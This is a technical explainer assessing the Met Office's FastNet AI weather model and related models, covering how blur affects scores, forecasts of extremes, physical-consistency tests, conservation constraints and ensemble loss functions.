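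The shortest wave that such a grid can represent is about 330 km long, so the Global Model gets no credit for correctly forecasting a narrow band of strong wind or the effect of a valley. But the averaging also protects it from the double penalty when it puts such features slightly in the wrong place. The scores are a reasonable way to compare forecasts of large-scale weather but are of little use for judging local forecasts.

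The coarse grid also hides some of FastNet's faults. The mesh patterns are about 400 km in size, and averaging over 167 km removes nearly half the power of a 400 km ripple. The grid hides much of the benefit of a sharper model as well. It would be too coarse to show the 160 km detail that Subich et al. reported in their retrained GraphCast.

### How much of the lead comes from blur?

Part of FastNet's lead over the sharper Global Model may come from smoothness, since blurring a forecast lowers RMSE without adding skill. Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues (2025) set out to estimate how much of the reported advantage of AI models comes from smoothing alone in *On the effective resolution of AI weather models*.

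They show mathematically that an ideal, perfectly trained AI model predicts the mean of the possible outcomes over the range of lead times in its loss function. The same team's poster, *On the effective resolution of deterministic AI weather models*, outlines the argument and uses a physics-based ensemble to approximate the possible outcomes.

*On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models* (Selz, Allen and colleagues, 2026) compares this theory with forecasts from four AI models: Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora, and GenCast, which Google DeepMind designed to produce ensembles. The team used four versions of Pangu-Weather, with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. If the theory is right, the 24-hour version should blur the most, because each of its steps covers the most uncertainty. The team concludes that the theory holds approximately, and uses the forecasts to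 show its limits.

FastNet's behaviour broadly fits this. Its fine-tuning covered at most three days, so its forecasts should not get much smoother after that. Daub and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned v1.0 on short rollouts, the blurring grew only slowly beyond a lead time of about 48 hours.

Restoring the full spread of an optimally blurred forecast raises its MSE by a factor of $2/(1+r)$, where $r$ is its correlation with the truth. In terms of RMSE, blur therefore gives the following advantage:

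| Correlation with the truth | Reduction in RMSE from blur alone |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 5.1% |
| 0.6 | 10.6% |

Blur may improve scores more as forecasts become less certain. Selz and colleagues found that it improves them most at longer lead times. This may help explain why baseline FastNet overtook the Global Model on 500 hPa geopotential only after several days. That variable varies little at small scales, so blur could improve its score only slightly until the large waves became uncertain.

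### A fairer comparison

To compare models fairly, Selz and colleagues suggest spectral rescaling, which gives both forecasts the same amount of variation at each scale before scoring them. On the poster, they make ECMWF's physics-based forecast as smooth as the AI model's. In terms of the power spectrum, this amounts to multiplying the physics-based forecast's waves at each wavenumber $k$ by

$$\sqrt{P_k(\text{AI})/P_k(\text{physics})}.$$

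The waves stay where they are, so each forecast keeps its correlation with the truth at that scale.

Rescaling can reverse the ranking. Suppose that at one scale an AI forecast has a correlation of 0.6 and keeps 60% of the true amplitude, while a physics-based forecast has a correlation of 0.65 and keeps all of it. Their MSEs are 0.64 and 0.70, so the AI forecast appears better. Reducing the physics-based forecast to 60% of the true amplitude lowers its MSE to 0.58, which is below the AI forecast's because the physics-based forecast has a higher correlation.

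Neither FastNet team reports such a test. Some of baseline FastNet's lead over the Global Model must come from blur, but the published scores do not show how much. Seegebrecht, Wahl and colleagues are developing another method for separating the effects that make such comparisons unfair. They are testing it partly on a shared collection of AI and physics-based forecasts from several national weather services and research institutions.

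The sharper versions of FastNet are better evidence of real skill. The model trained with the spherical harmonic loss kept far more small-scale variation than the baseline but still had a lower RMSE than the Global Model at every lead time for every variable except 500 hPa geopotential. Blur therefore cannot explain all of FastNet's advantage. This is probably also true of v1.1, which was trained with the same loss, although the preprint does not include its power spectrum.

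However, even a sharp forecast can gain from averaging by showing two fairly strong storms where only one can occur. Spectral rescaling would not remove this advantage, because such a forecast can have the same power as one that shows a single storm.

A physics-based ensemble average has the same advantage, so it would be a fairer comparison for FastNet on RMSE. The Global Model forecasts in these tests were deterministic, so each predicted a single outcome rather than an average of several.

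## Does it forecast severe storms better?

The spherical harmonic loss gave FastNet more realistic peak winds in a hurricane, but the storm's central pressure was still too high. The only other evidence is a small shift in errors across the strong winds of 2022. In both tests, the FastNet team compared the new version with baseline FastNet, which blurs its forecasts, and not with the Global Model, so the results don't show whether it forecasts severe storms better than the Global Model.

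### Hurricane Ian

Hurricane Ian reached category 5, the highest on the scale, and struck western Cuba and the south-eastern United States in late September 2022. Dunstan and colleagues examined forecasts for 18:00 UTC on 28 September, when Ian was near its peak and coming ashore in south-western Florida. FastNet's training data end in 2020, so they don't include the storm.

The team compared forecasts from the baseline and from the version fine-tuned with the spherical harmonic loss with ERA5. They mapped sea-level pressure and the wind at 850 hPa in forecasts made 24, 48 and 96 hours ahead, and plotted the highest wind and the lowest pressure in the area against lead time.

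The baseline's peak winds were far too weak and its storm was too smooth, especially around the centre. The new version kept the hurricane's structure at longer lead times, and its peak winds were more accurate at lead times of about five days or more. Both versions missed much of the fall in central pressure, so the new version's fairly realistic winds came with too shallow a centre. In real hurricanes, stronger winds usually come with deeper centres.

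Dunstan and colleagues think the coarse grid is the likely reason. FastNet's grid points are about 104 km apart, and the eye of a strong hurricane is usually only a few tens of kilometres wide, so the eye can fit between grid points. But the team may have compared the forecasts with ERA5 data on FastNet's own grid, as they did for the power spectra. In that case, the ERA5 data had lost the same detail, and a perfect FastNet forecast could have matched them. The shortfall would then come from what the network learned or from its internal mesh, which is about twice as coarse as the grid.

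ERA5 is also a poor standard for judging hurricane forecasts. A category 5 storm has sustained surface winds of at least 70 m/s in a narrow ring, which ERA5's 31 km grid cannot fully represent. Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues (2026) warn in *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* that even ECMWF's 9 km analysis may be too coarse to capture the most localised wind peaks in cyclones. A forecast that matches ERA5 therefore underestimates Ian's strongest winds.

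### Strong winds throughout 2022

For a broader test, Dunstan and colleagues took the cases in 2022 in which ERA5's 850 hPa wind exceeded 30 m/s, the strongest 0.5% of winds. If they used every grid point and every six-hourly state, that is about 300,000 cases, though many are neighbouring points in the same storm. For each case, they plotted the error in sea-level pressure against the error in wind speed 72 hours into the forecast.

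The two versions produced very similar plots. Both predicted pressure reasonably well but tended to make the wind too weak. The baseline more often combined pressure that was too low with wind that was too weak, which the team calls physically inconsistent because a deeper low normally brings stronger winds. The new version more often combined weak wind with pressure that was too high, and these errors are consistent with each other. It also forecast strong winds more often and tended to overestimate some of them.

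However, the baseline's combination of low pressure and weak wind is not always unphysical. Wind depends on how steeply the pressure changes from place to place, so it is light at the centre of a low, where the pressure is lowest. For example, a bell-shaped low might be 50 hPa deep, with surroundings at 1,010 hPa and its steepest slope 300 km from the centre. The pressure at a point on that steepest slope is about 980 hPa. If a forecast moves the whole storm 200 km towards that point, the pressure there falls to about 963 hPa and the slope halves. The forecast then has low pressure and weak wind at that point, even though the storm is realistic.

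Position errors probably affected both versions about equally, since retraining GraphCast with the same loss did not change its cyclone positions. Blur is a more likely cause of the difference. Blurring raises the pressure at the centre of a low and makes the low wider, so in a ring around the centre the pressure drops while the wind weakens. The test is therefore further evidence that the new version blurs less, but only weak evidence that it has learned how pressure and wind are related.

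The team also chose the cases by what happened in ERA5, which leaves out false alarms. If FastNet had forecast a 35 m/s wind and ERA5 showed only 20 m/s, the case would not have counted. This omission matters because FastNet has begun to overestimate some winds.

### What the announcement claims

Under the heading "Better performance in extreme weather", the Met Office lists four improvements and attributes them to tests on Ian and Storm Ciarán. The preprint supports them to different degrees:

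| Claimed improvement | Evidence in the preprint |
|---|---|
| More realistic storm core | Maps of Ian from the spherical harmonic version, with central pressure still too high |
| Better pressure–wind relationships | Small shift in errors across the strong winds of 2022, same version |
| Higher, more accurate peak winds | Ian at 850 hPa, same version |
| Clearer gradients at longer lead times | Maps of Ian, same version; smoother pressure for Ciarán from the gradient-trained version and v1.1 |

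The pressure–wind result does not come from either named storm. The Ian and strong-wind results do not come from v1.1, the version the team released. The direct evidence on strong winds for v1.1 is the test of 10 m winds six hours ahead, and six hours is too short a range for most storm warnings.

### Storm Ciarán and a thousand other cyclones

When the team began this work, AI models were already known to predict winds that were too weak in otherwise good storm forecasts. Charlton-Perez and colleagues had compared four models on Storm Ciarán: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of NVIDIA's FourCastNet. In forecasts started two days before the strongest winds, all four predicted the storm's track well. Their final central pressures were between 951 and 955 hPa, compared with 954 hPa in ERA5.

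The winds were much worse:

| Source | Peak 10 m wind in Ciarán |
|---|---|
| Four AI models | 25–26 m/s |
| ERA5 | 30 m/s |
| ECMWF's operational analysis | 34 m/s |
| ECMWF's physics-based forecast | 36 m/s |

The AI models predicted the storm's depth correctly and put its strong winds in the right area, south-west of the centre, where the pressure gradient was steep. But they missed the band of strongest winds that ran along the lines of equal pressure, and they smeared the sharp front that wrapped around the centre. Charlton-Perez and colleagues could largely rule out the training data as the cause of the weak winds, because physics-based forecasts made with the same system as ERA5 did not have them.

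Dacre and colleagues then tested whether the findings from one storm held more widely. They tracked 1,008 cyclones across the Northern Hemisphere between October 2023 and March 2024, in daily forecasts from seven AI models. The AI models predicted the tracks about as well as ECMWF's physics-based model out to ten days. But all seven underestimated peak winds, even at short lead times, and by day ten their cyclones were more than 5 hPa too shallow. ECMWF's model had no such bias in wind or pressure. It had the advantage of starting from the same 9 km analysis that the forecasts were checked against, while the AI models started from ERA5, but that should matter mostly on the first day.

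The size of the fault varies between models. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes a comparison of tropical cyclones in which Aurora came closer to ERA5's range of storm intensities than Pangu-Weather, which had larger errors for the strongest cyclones. Dacre and colleagues' method would suit FastNet because it measures each storm's position, central pressure and peak wind separately. A forecast that puts a strong wind 200 km from its true place would then score well for strength but lose marks for position.

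### Weather without precedent

FastNet was not trained on Hurricane Ian, but its training years include other category 5 storms, such as Katrina in 2005. Forecasting weather more extreme than anything in the training data is a harder test. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another AI model, Fuxi, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Dumé (2026) reported the result for Physics World in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*.

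Zhang and colleagues found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month in every grid cell on land outside Antarctica. They then collected the cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. The 2020 cases included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells. The physics-based benchmark was HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast.

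Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly had lower errors than HRES. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had lower errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest at short range. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record, as if the forecasts had what the researchers call a soft cap. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, says in Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that AI models are "relatively constrained to the range of this dataset".

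### A cap, or an average?

Growing errors do not prove that a cap exists. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even an ideal forecast of the average outcome falls short when someone looks only at the cases that turned out extreme. The size of the shortfall follows from the forecast's spread $s$ and its correlation with the truth $r$, in the same units as before. If forecast and truth both follow a bell curve, the average forecast on occasions when the outcome is $t$ is

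$$E[f \mid t] = s\,r\,t.$$

The best forecast under MSE, with $s = r$, falls short by $(1-r^2)\,t$ on average. A forecast with the full spread, $s = 1$, falls short by $(1-r)\,t$. With a correlation of 0.9:

| Outcome (standard deviations above average) | Average shortfall, best forecast under MSE | Average shortfall, full spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

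The shortfall grows linearly, much as Zhang and colleagues observed, although the formula puts no cap on the forecast. Restoring the full spread roughly halves the shortfall. A sharper FastNet should therefore look better on extreme cases even if its forecasts contain no more information about them.

Scoring only the extremes that occurred rewards a model for predicting extremes too often, a selection problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and added a comparison restricted to cases where both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES still did better. HRES also had the better trade-off between missed records and false alarms.

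In October 2026 Zhang co-wrote a study that qualifies the original conclusion. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared HRES with three AI models on the records of 2022, and judged them all against the same ECMWF analyses. Their miss and false-alarm rates, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead, give these figures for every 100 records that occurred:

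| Model | Heat records caught | Heat false alarms | Wind records caught | Wind false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 99 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 4 | 14 |

HRES correctly forecast about four times as many wind records as GraphCast or Aurora, but it also raised many more false alarms. It did better than both when Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that occurred. It did much worse at longer lead times under a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Neither weighting suits everyone, and someone deciding whether to evacuate a coast may accept several false alarms to avoid one miss.

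Biegert and colleagues conclude that the models contain roughly the same information about extremes and differ mainly in how readily they forecast them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that, after statistical recalibration of each model's forecasts, GraphCast and Fuxi were more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds.

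The results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison judged the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid, with forecasts two days ahead. On heat and cold records, the AI models had lower errors than HRES when all the models were judged against ERA5, but higher errors when all were judged against ECMWF's analysis. HRES had smaller errors on the wind records that occurred with either dataset, so the case against single AI forecasts is strongest for wind, which matters most in a storm.

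### AI ensembles on record-breaking weather

Zhang and colleagues expected AI models that forecast a range of outcomes to have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same data. Two studies from October 2026 found otherwise for temperature. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the heat of 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles. The AI models' overall advantage on heat extremes also held when forecasts were checked against weather station measurements.

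Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on record heat, cold and wind. Their score counts both misses and false alarms. Two days ahead, all four beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold records. On wind records, three beat it by 16–19%, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, two of those three lost their advantage for winds far above the old record. There were only 200 such cases in 2022, each a place and time where the wind exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations of the yearly maximum for that month.

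These results are evidence against a general rule that AI cannot forecast beyond its training record. They do not show that FastNet can do so, because FastNet gives a single forecast and none of these studies included it.

### Would a sharper FastNet cope with records?

The Met Office says that many AI models struggle with extremes because these are rare in training data. They remain just as rare with the new loss, because FastNet still learns from the same years of ERA5. If a storm is stronger than any in those years, the loss gives FastNet no example of how it should develop.

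Some evidence suggests that AI models forecast severe storms much better when they have been trained on similar ones. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones substantially better when its training data included such storms. They also cite a more hopeful case, in which GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar weather had occurred in other regions. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines the Dubai rainfall and uses "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but so rare that it is absent from the historical record.

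The same kind of transfer might happen in FastNet, since a record-breaking storm in Cornwall may resemble an ordinary one near Iceland. But FastNet's inputs include location, so it could equally learn what is normal for each place and keep its forecasts close to those norms.

Running the baseline and v1.1 on the wind records of 2022 would help to settle this. v1.1, the sharper model, should catch more records but also raise more false alarms. To show whether v1.1 has new skill or only amplifies the baseline's forecasts, the test would also need a copy of those forecasts with every departure from normal scaled up until they predicted as many records as v1.1.

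## Do its forecasts obey the laws of physics?

FastNet's forecasts may follow physical laws closely, but nothing in the design that Dunstan and colleagues describe forces them to. Training only makes the network's output resemble ERA5. The team's tests also cover only part of what "physically consistent" can mean:

| Meaning | Example of a failure | What the FastNet team measured |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic variation at each scale | Fronts and storms are too smooth | Power spectra |
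| Plausible relations between variables | A deep low has only light winds around it | Pressure and wind errors in strong winds; maps of geostrophic wind |
| Values within physical bounds | Humidity is negative | No test reported |
| Conservation of mass, water and energy | The atmosphere gains air during the forecast | No test reported |

There is little evidence on whether FastNet's forecasts preserve the physical relations between variables. The team calculated the geostrophic wind from FastNet's pressure field but did not check whether it agreed with the wind that FastNet forecast. Garg and colleagues score AI models on four such relations, including geostrophic balance and hydrostatic balance, which links the thickness of a layer of air to its temperature.

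FastNet could also break simple physical limits on the quantities it forecasts. Humidity cannot be negative, and the dew point at 2 m (the temperature at which the air would become saturated) should not be noticeably higher than the air temperature at that height.

The new loss functions use knowledge of how real weather varies, but they contain no conservation law or equation of motion. Scott Hosking's phrase in the announcement, "embedding physics", therefore somewhat overstates what they do.

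### A correct spectrum is not enough

A forecast needs a realistic power spectrum, because without enough small-scale power it cannot contain sharp fronts. But the spectrum measures only how strong the waves are, and a weather map also depends on where their crests lie.

If ten waves of different lengths each have an amplitude of 1°C and all their crests meet at one place, the temperature there is 10°C above average. If each wave then moves by a random distance, the temperature there typically differs from the average by only about 2°C, but the spectrum stays the same. Shifting the waves in a real weather map this way would turn its fronts and cyclones into shapeless blotches.

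In the mathematics, each wave has a complex coefficient $\alpha$, whose size gives the wave's amplitude and whose angle gives its position. The power at wavenumber $k$ is

$$P_k = \sum_l |\alpha_{k,l}|^2,$$

where $l$ runs over the wave patterns with that wavenumber. Shifting a wave by an angle $\theta$ multiplies $\alpha$ by $e^{i\theta}$, which leaves $|\alpha|^2$ unchanged. Coherence does change, because each wave's contribution to it is multiplied by $\cos\theta$. With random shifts, these contributions average to zero.

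The spherical harmonic loss scores coherence as well as power, so a scrambled map does not pass as a good forecast. In units of the true power at one scale, the expected losses are:

| Forecast | MSE | Spherical harmonic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 |
| Correct power, waves randomly shifted | 2 | 2 |
| No variation at all | 1 | 3 |

The new loss solves only part of the problem. At a scale where the model has no skill, MSE is lower for a forecast with no variation than for one with variation of the right strength in the wrong places, but the new loss is lower for the second forecast. Training with it can therefore lead a model to add variation even when it cannot predict where that variation belongs. Dunstan and colleagues plot FastNet's power but not its coherence, so their spectra cannot show how much of the restored detail is in the right place.

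The loss also scores each variable separately, so forecasts of pressure and wind could each have realistic variation and fair coherence with ERA5 without being physically consistent with each other.

### Blurred forecasts can still be balanced

Blurring does not necessarily break the relation between pressure and wind. Geostrophic wind is proportional to the slope of the pressure field, so if two possible storms are each in balance, their average is too, with weaker slopes and correspondingly weaker winds.

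*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) supports this. It measures how far winds depart from geostrophic balance in GraphCast, Aurora and a third AI model, ArchesWeather. Compared with full-resolution ERA5, the winds in all three were too close to balance on most levels, most of all in ArchesWeather. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed ERA5 to each model's effective resolution.

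Kinetic energy behaves differently because it depends on the square of the wind speed. If the wind at some place is equally likely to be 20 m/s or calm, the average of the two is 10 m/s. A forecast of 10 m/s has half the average kinetic energy of the two outcomes. So an MSE-trained model can keep pressure and wind in balance while losing much of the energy in small-scale winds.

The new loss restores that energy, but it could upset the balance between pressure and wind. It pushes each towards its full strength separately, and real wind includes motion that the pressure slope does not explain. If the model cannot predict that motion, it may make up the missing power by strengthening the balanced part of the wind too much. Comparing FastNet's forecast wind with its geostrophic wind, before and after retraining, would show whether this happens.

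### Preferences and constraints

A penalty in the loss function is a soft constraint, meaning that it discourages physically impossible values but does not rule them out. For example, a penalty for negative humidity makes negative values rarer, but training may still leave a few if that reduces errors elsewhere. The penalty applies only during training, so it cannot correct a bad value in a new forecast.

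A hard constraint is part of the calculation that produces every forecast. For humidity, the last step could replace each output $x$ with $\max(0, x)$, which makes a negative value impossible. Developers can also clip negative values after training, but then the network has not learned with the limit in place, which matters for rain.

### Conserving air, water and energy in FuXi

Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, added hard constraints to the AI model FuXi. They trained two 1° versions on ERA5 data for 1979–2018, one with the constraints and one without. After each six-hour step, the constrained version makes four corrections:

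1. It sets negative amounts of water and rain to zero.
2. It adjusts the water in the air below the 600 hPa level so that the global mass of dry air stays at its starting value.
3. It multiplies rainfall everywhere by one factor so that the global water budget balances.
4. It multiplies temperature everywhere by one factor so that the energy stored in the atmosphere changes by the amount that enters or leaves it.

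The third step adjusts rainfall so that its total equals evaporation minus any increase in the water held in the air. For example, if evaporation adds 100 units of water, the amount held in the air does not change and the model forecasts 104 units of rain, the scheme reduces rain everywhere by about 4%. The order of the steps matters because the water correction in step 2 changes the budgets in steps 3 and 4.

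The corrections reduced the error in dry air mass by 80–95%, and the remaining error came from limited numerical precision. The water imbalance fell by a factor of at least a million. The energy imbalance fell from around $10^{16}$ watts, or roughly 20 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, to around $10^9$ watts. The unconstrained version's imbalances were about as large as those in ERA5, which does not strictly conserve mass or energy either.

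These guarantees cover only global totals, so a forecast could still create water over the Sahara and destroy the same amount over the Pacific. The dry-air correction also holds total water constant, whereas the real amount changes slowly with the seasons. This happens because the correction calculates mass between fixed pressures of 1 and 1,000 hPa, where the combined mass of dry air and water cannot change.

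Rain forecasts improved most. The team scored them with SEEPS, which sorts rainfall into dry, light and heavy categories based on the local climate. One and two days ahead, the unconstrained version was about 20% worse than ECMWF's HRES. The constrained version was only slightly worse than HRES until day three, and 5–7% better after that. It largely stopped forecasting drizzle in places such as the Sahara and the South Pole.

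The schemes improved forecasts of other variables less than Sha and colleagues say in their conclusion. There, they credit the schemes with typical improvements of 5%, and up to 10% for moisture, but their detailed results give similar figures for both versions of FuXi compared with HRES. At 850 hPa, for example, the schemes improved moisture forecasts only slightly, from day six onwards.

The constraints also did not reduce blur. Both versions lost small-scale energy beyond about wavenumber 40, and the loss grew with lead time. A forecast can therefore conserve mass and energy but still make storms too smooth. Because the constraints left the spectra unchanged, the constrained version did not gain accuracy by blurring more. Sha and colleagues' journal version, published in November 2025, reports the same main benefits.

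### Keeping rain above zero in AIFS

ECMWF used a simpler constraint in AIFS, its operational AI model. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes "bounding layers" that limit the model's final output. The model's previous version often forecast negative rainfall. It also forecast more convective rain (from showers and thunderstorms) than total rain, which includes it.

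The new layers apply three kinds of limit:

| Limit | Variables |
|---|---|
| Never below zero | Total rain and snow, humidity, total water in the air, runoff, sunlight at the surface |
| Between 0 and 1 | Total cloud cover, soil moisture |
| A fraction of a total | Convective rain and snowfall; low, medium and high cloud |

For the last group, the model forecasts a fraction between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the total, so convective rain can never exceed total rain.

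The limit on rain also corrects a problem in MSE training. Suppose the model forecasts −0.2 mm at a dry place and 0.25 mm at a place where 0.45 mm fell. Both forecasts are 0.2 mm too low, so training pushes both upwards equally. Raising the forecast for the wet place is useful, but raising the one for the dry place tends to push it above zero, which produces false drizzle. The bounding layer changes −0.2 mm to zero before the loss is calculated, so the dry place has no error and training doesn't push its forecast upwards.

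The team tested this explanation by retraining the new model with the same data and settings but without the limit on rain. The retrained model's SEEPS score for summer 2023 was about the same as the previous version's, so most of the improvement in rain forecasts came from the limit. In one five-day forecast, the model without the limit had dry or negative values at about 10% of grid points, compared with 30% for the model with the limit. Almost all the extra wet points had light rain.

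Overall, rain forecasts improved by up to 12%, equivalent to about one extra day of useful forecast. This is stronger evidence for a particular constraint than the FuXi experiment provides, because the team changed only one thing. In the FuXi experiment, Sha and colleagues both enforced conservation and set negative rain to zero, and their comparison does not separate the two effects. Some of FuXi's improvement on drizzle may have come from the simpler correction, setting negative rain to zero.

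AIFS still forecasts too little heavy rain, which Moldovan and colleagues attribute mainly to the model's coarser grid and the smoothing caused by training on mean squared error. AIFS also does not conserve mass or energy. Moldovan and colleagues expect the resulting errors to be small compared with ordinary forecast errors over ten days, but have not measured them.

### What physical tests find in other models

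*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) offers a common set of conservation, spectral and balance tests for physical consistency. The conservation tests track the global amounts of dry air, water and energy. The spectral tests compare the wind's kinetic energy at each scale with ERA5's. The balance tests check how pressure, wind and temperature relate to one another.

The team tested Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, FuXi, HRES and NeuralGCM, a hybrid model with a physics-based core. They used one ten-day forecast for each day of 2020. These are some of the results at day ten:

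| Test | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air drift (% per day) | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | −0.0001 | – |
| Water drift (% per day) | −0.10 | −0.27 | +0.18 | +0.02 | – |
| Energy drift (% per day) | −0.010 | −0.018 | −0.002 | +0.003 | – |
| Effective resolution (km) | 112 | 505 | 1,127 | 315 | 3,128 |
| Excess geostrophic imbalance (m/s) | +0.2 | +1.8 | +2.1 | −0.5 | +28.8 |
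| Excess hydrostatic imbalance (m²/s²) | −1.7 | −12.3 | −19.5 | −11.9 | −33.6 |

The archive of forecasts had no humidity data for FuXi, so the team could not test conservation in that model's forecasts. The team measured water and energy drift relative to ERA5's own trends. At the measured rates, Pangu-Weather loses about 2.7% of the atmosphere's water over ten days and GraphCast gains about 1.8%.

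Physics-based models do not always perform best on conservation tests. HRES lost about 1% of its water in ten days, and its energy drifted more than GraphCast's. NeuralGCM's dry-air result is less impressive than it looks. Its archived forecasts did not include surface pressure, which accounts for nearly all of the calculated mass, so the team used ERA5's surface pressure instead.

In the two balance tests, the ideal score is zero, which means that a model departs from balance as much as ERA5 does. Real air is never perfectly balanced, especially in storms. The negative hydrostatic scores therefore mean that the AI models' forecasts are too close to hydrostatic balance, which the team attributes to smoothing.

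FuXi shows why spectral and balance tests need to be separate. At day five, its spectrum was closer to ERA5's than those of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, by a logarithmic error like the one used for FastNet. But its excess geostrophic imbalance was about 17 m/s, compared with 1.7 m/s for Pangu-Weather and 0.4 m/s for GraphCast. FuXi had too much energy at fine scales, possibly from artificial noise. Small ripples in the pressure field could produce much of the imbalance, as FastNet's honeycomb pattern did in maps of geostrophic wind.

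The effective resolutions depend on the chosen cut-off. Kasteleyn and colleagues use the scale at which a model's energy falls to half of ERA5's. By this measure, NeuralGCM stays at 315 km, the limit of its grid, throughout the forecast. With a cut-off of a 10% loss, its resolution worsens from 679 km after 12 hours to 2,502 km after ten days. This helps to explain why *FourCastNet 3* (2025), which compares wind spectra at 60° north, reports that NeuralGCM progressively blurs its forecasts.

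Ordinary accuracy scores are a poor guide to these faults. Across Pangu-Weather's daily forecasts, RMSE explained at most 21% of the variation in any of the eight physical scores that the team compared with it, and usually much less. A forecast with a low RMSE is therefore not necessarily physically consistent, though this result does not show whether more accurate models are generally more consistent.

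Kasteleyn and colleagues cite FastNet as an example of soft constraints, but they did not test it or the version of GraphCast that Subich et al. retrained. They also did not compare models by loss function. Their results therefore don't show whether the spherical harmonic loss improves conservation or balance. FastNet forecasts all six quantities that the tests need, so researchers could run the tests on both the baseline and v1.1.

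### Does physical consistency cost accuracy?

Developers can add soft constraints like FastNet's loss terms to almost any architecture with little extra computation. Such terms can also encourage properties that no exact equation describes, such as a realistic amount of small-scale variation.

Their effect on accuracy varies. Some of FastNet's changes raised its RMSE when used alone, but *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance* (2025) reports that fine-tuning an AI model with penalties for hydrostatic imbalance lowered its errors in geopotential, under two different sets of penalty weights. Favouring sharp forecasts conflicts with minimising MSE. But the forecast with the lowest MSE should already be close to hydrostatic balance, so penalising imbalance can help the model learn to produce it.

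Hard constraints guarantee the property they enforce, apart from rounding errors. In FuXi and AIFS, they improved rain forecasts without reducing overall accuracy. The main drawback was slower training, as each single-step pass through the data took FuXi about 60 minutes instead of 50. *PhysMetrics.Weather* gives no comparable figure for constrained and unconstrained versions of the same model, so the evidence on drawbacks comes from only a few experiments.

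*Physical Constraints in ML Weather Forecasting*, a commentary on this research, argues that constraints usually work best when built into the model. It cites work on climate models in which built-in constraints gave exact conservation without reducing skill, while penalties gave only approximate conservation. But a hard constraint suits only a rule that always holds. Geostrophic balance is better treated as a preference, because forcing winds to obey it exactly would remove real departures from it, including some that matter in storms.

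The two approaches can be combined by limiting the output of a model trained with the spherical harmonic loss. The commentary recommends getting the spectrum right first, then adding bounds, and enforcing conservation only if still necessary. FastNet could adopt a lower limit on humidity and a correction for dry air with its present outputs. To close the water and energy budgets as FuXi does, it would also have to forecast rain, evaporation, radiation and the heat exchanged with the surface.

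## Could ensembles or hybrid models remove the blur instead?

Training a model to produce a range of possible forecasts removes most of the blur from each one, although the simplest version of this training can leave too much fine detail. To correct this, developers of AI ensembles have added loss terms similar to FastNet's. Hybrid models instead use the equations of physics to produce some or all of the small-scale weather.

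### How random inputs prevent averaging

If a storm is equally likely to take either of two paths, a deterministic model such as FastNet can only forecast one of them or a blend of both. A probabilistic model also takes random numbers as input, and each new set of numbers produces a different forecast, called a member of the ensemble. The storm can then follow one path in half the members and the other path in the rest.

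Random inputs alone do not remove the blur. If training scored each member separately with MSE, the model would learn to ignore the random inputs, because each member would score best by forecasting the average. Developers mostly avoid this by scoring the members together or by training the network to turn noise into a forecast.

### A score for accuracy and spread

ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS takes the first approach. Its loss is based on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Subich et al. used to judge their GraphCast ensembles. For one quantity at one place, the expected score is

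$$\text{CRPS} = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent members and $y$ is the true value. The first term is the average error and the second is the credit for spread.

Suppose a cold front has an even chance of arriving before noon. The noon temperature will be 6°C if it does and 14°C if it doesn't. These are the average scores of four ensembles, where "or" means that each member is equally likely to give either value:

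| Members forecast | Average error | Credit for spread | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C every time | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6°C or 14°C | 4 | 2 | **2** |
| 2°C or 18°C | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 0°C or 8°C | 7 | 2 | 5 |

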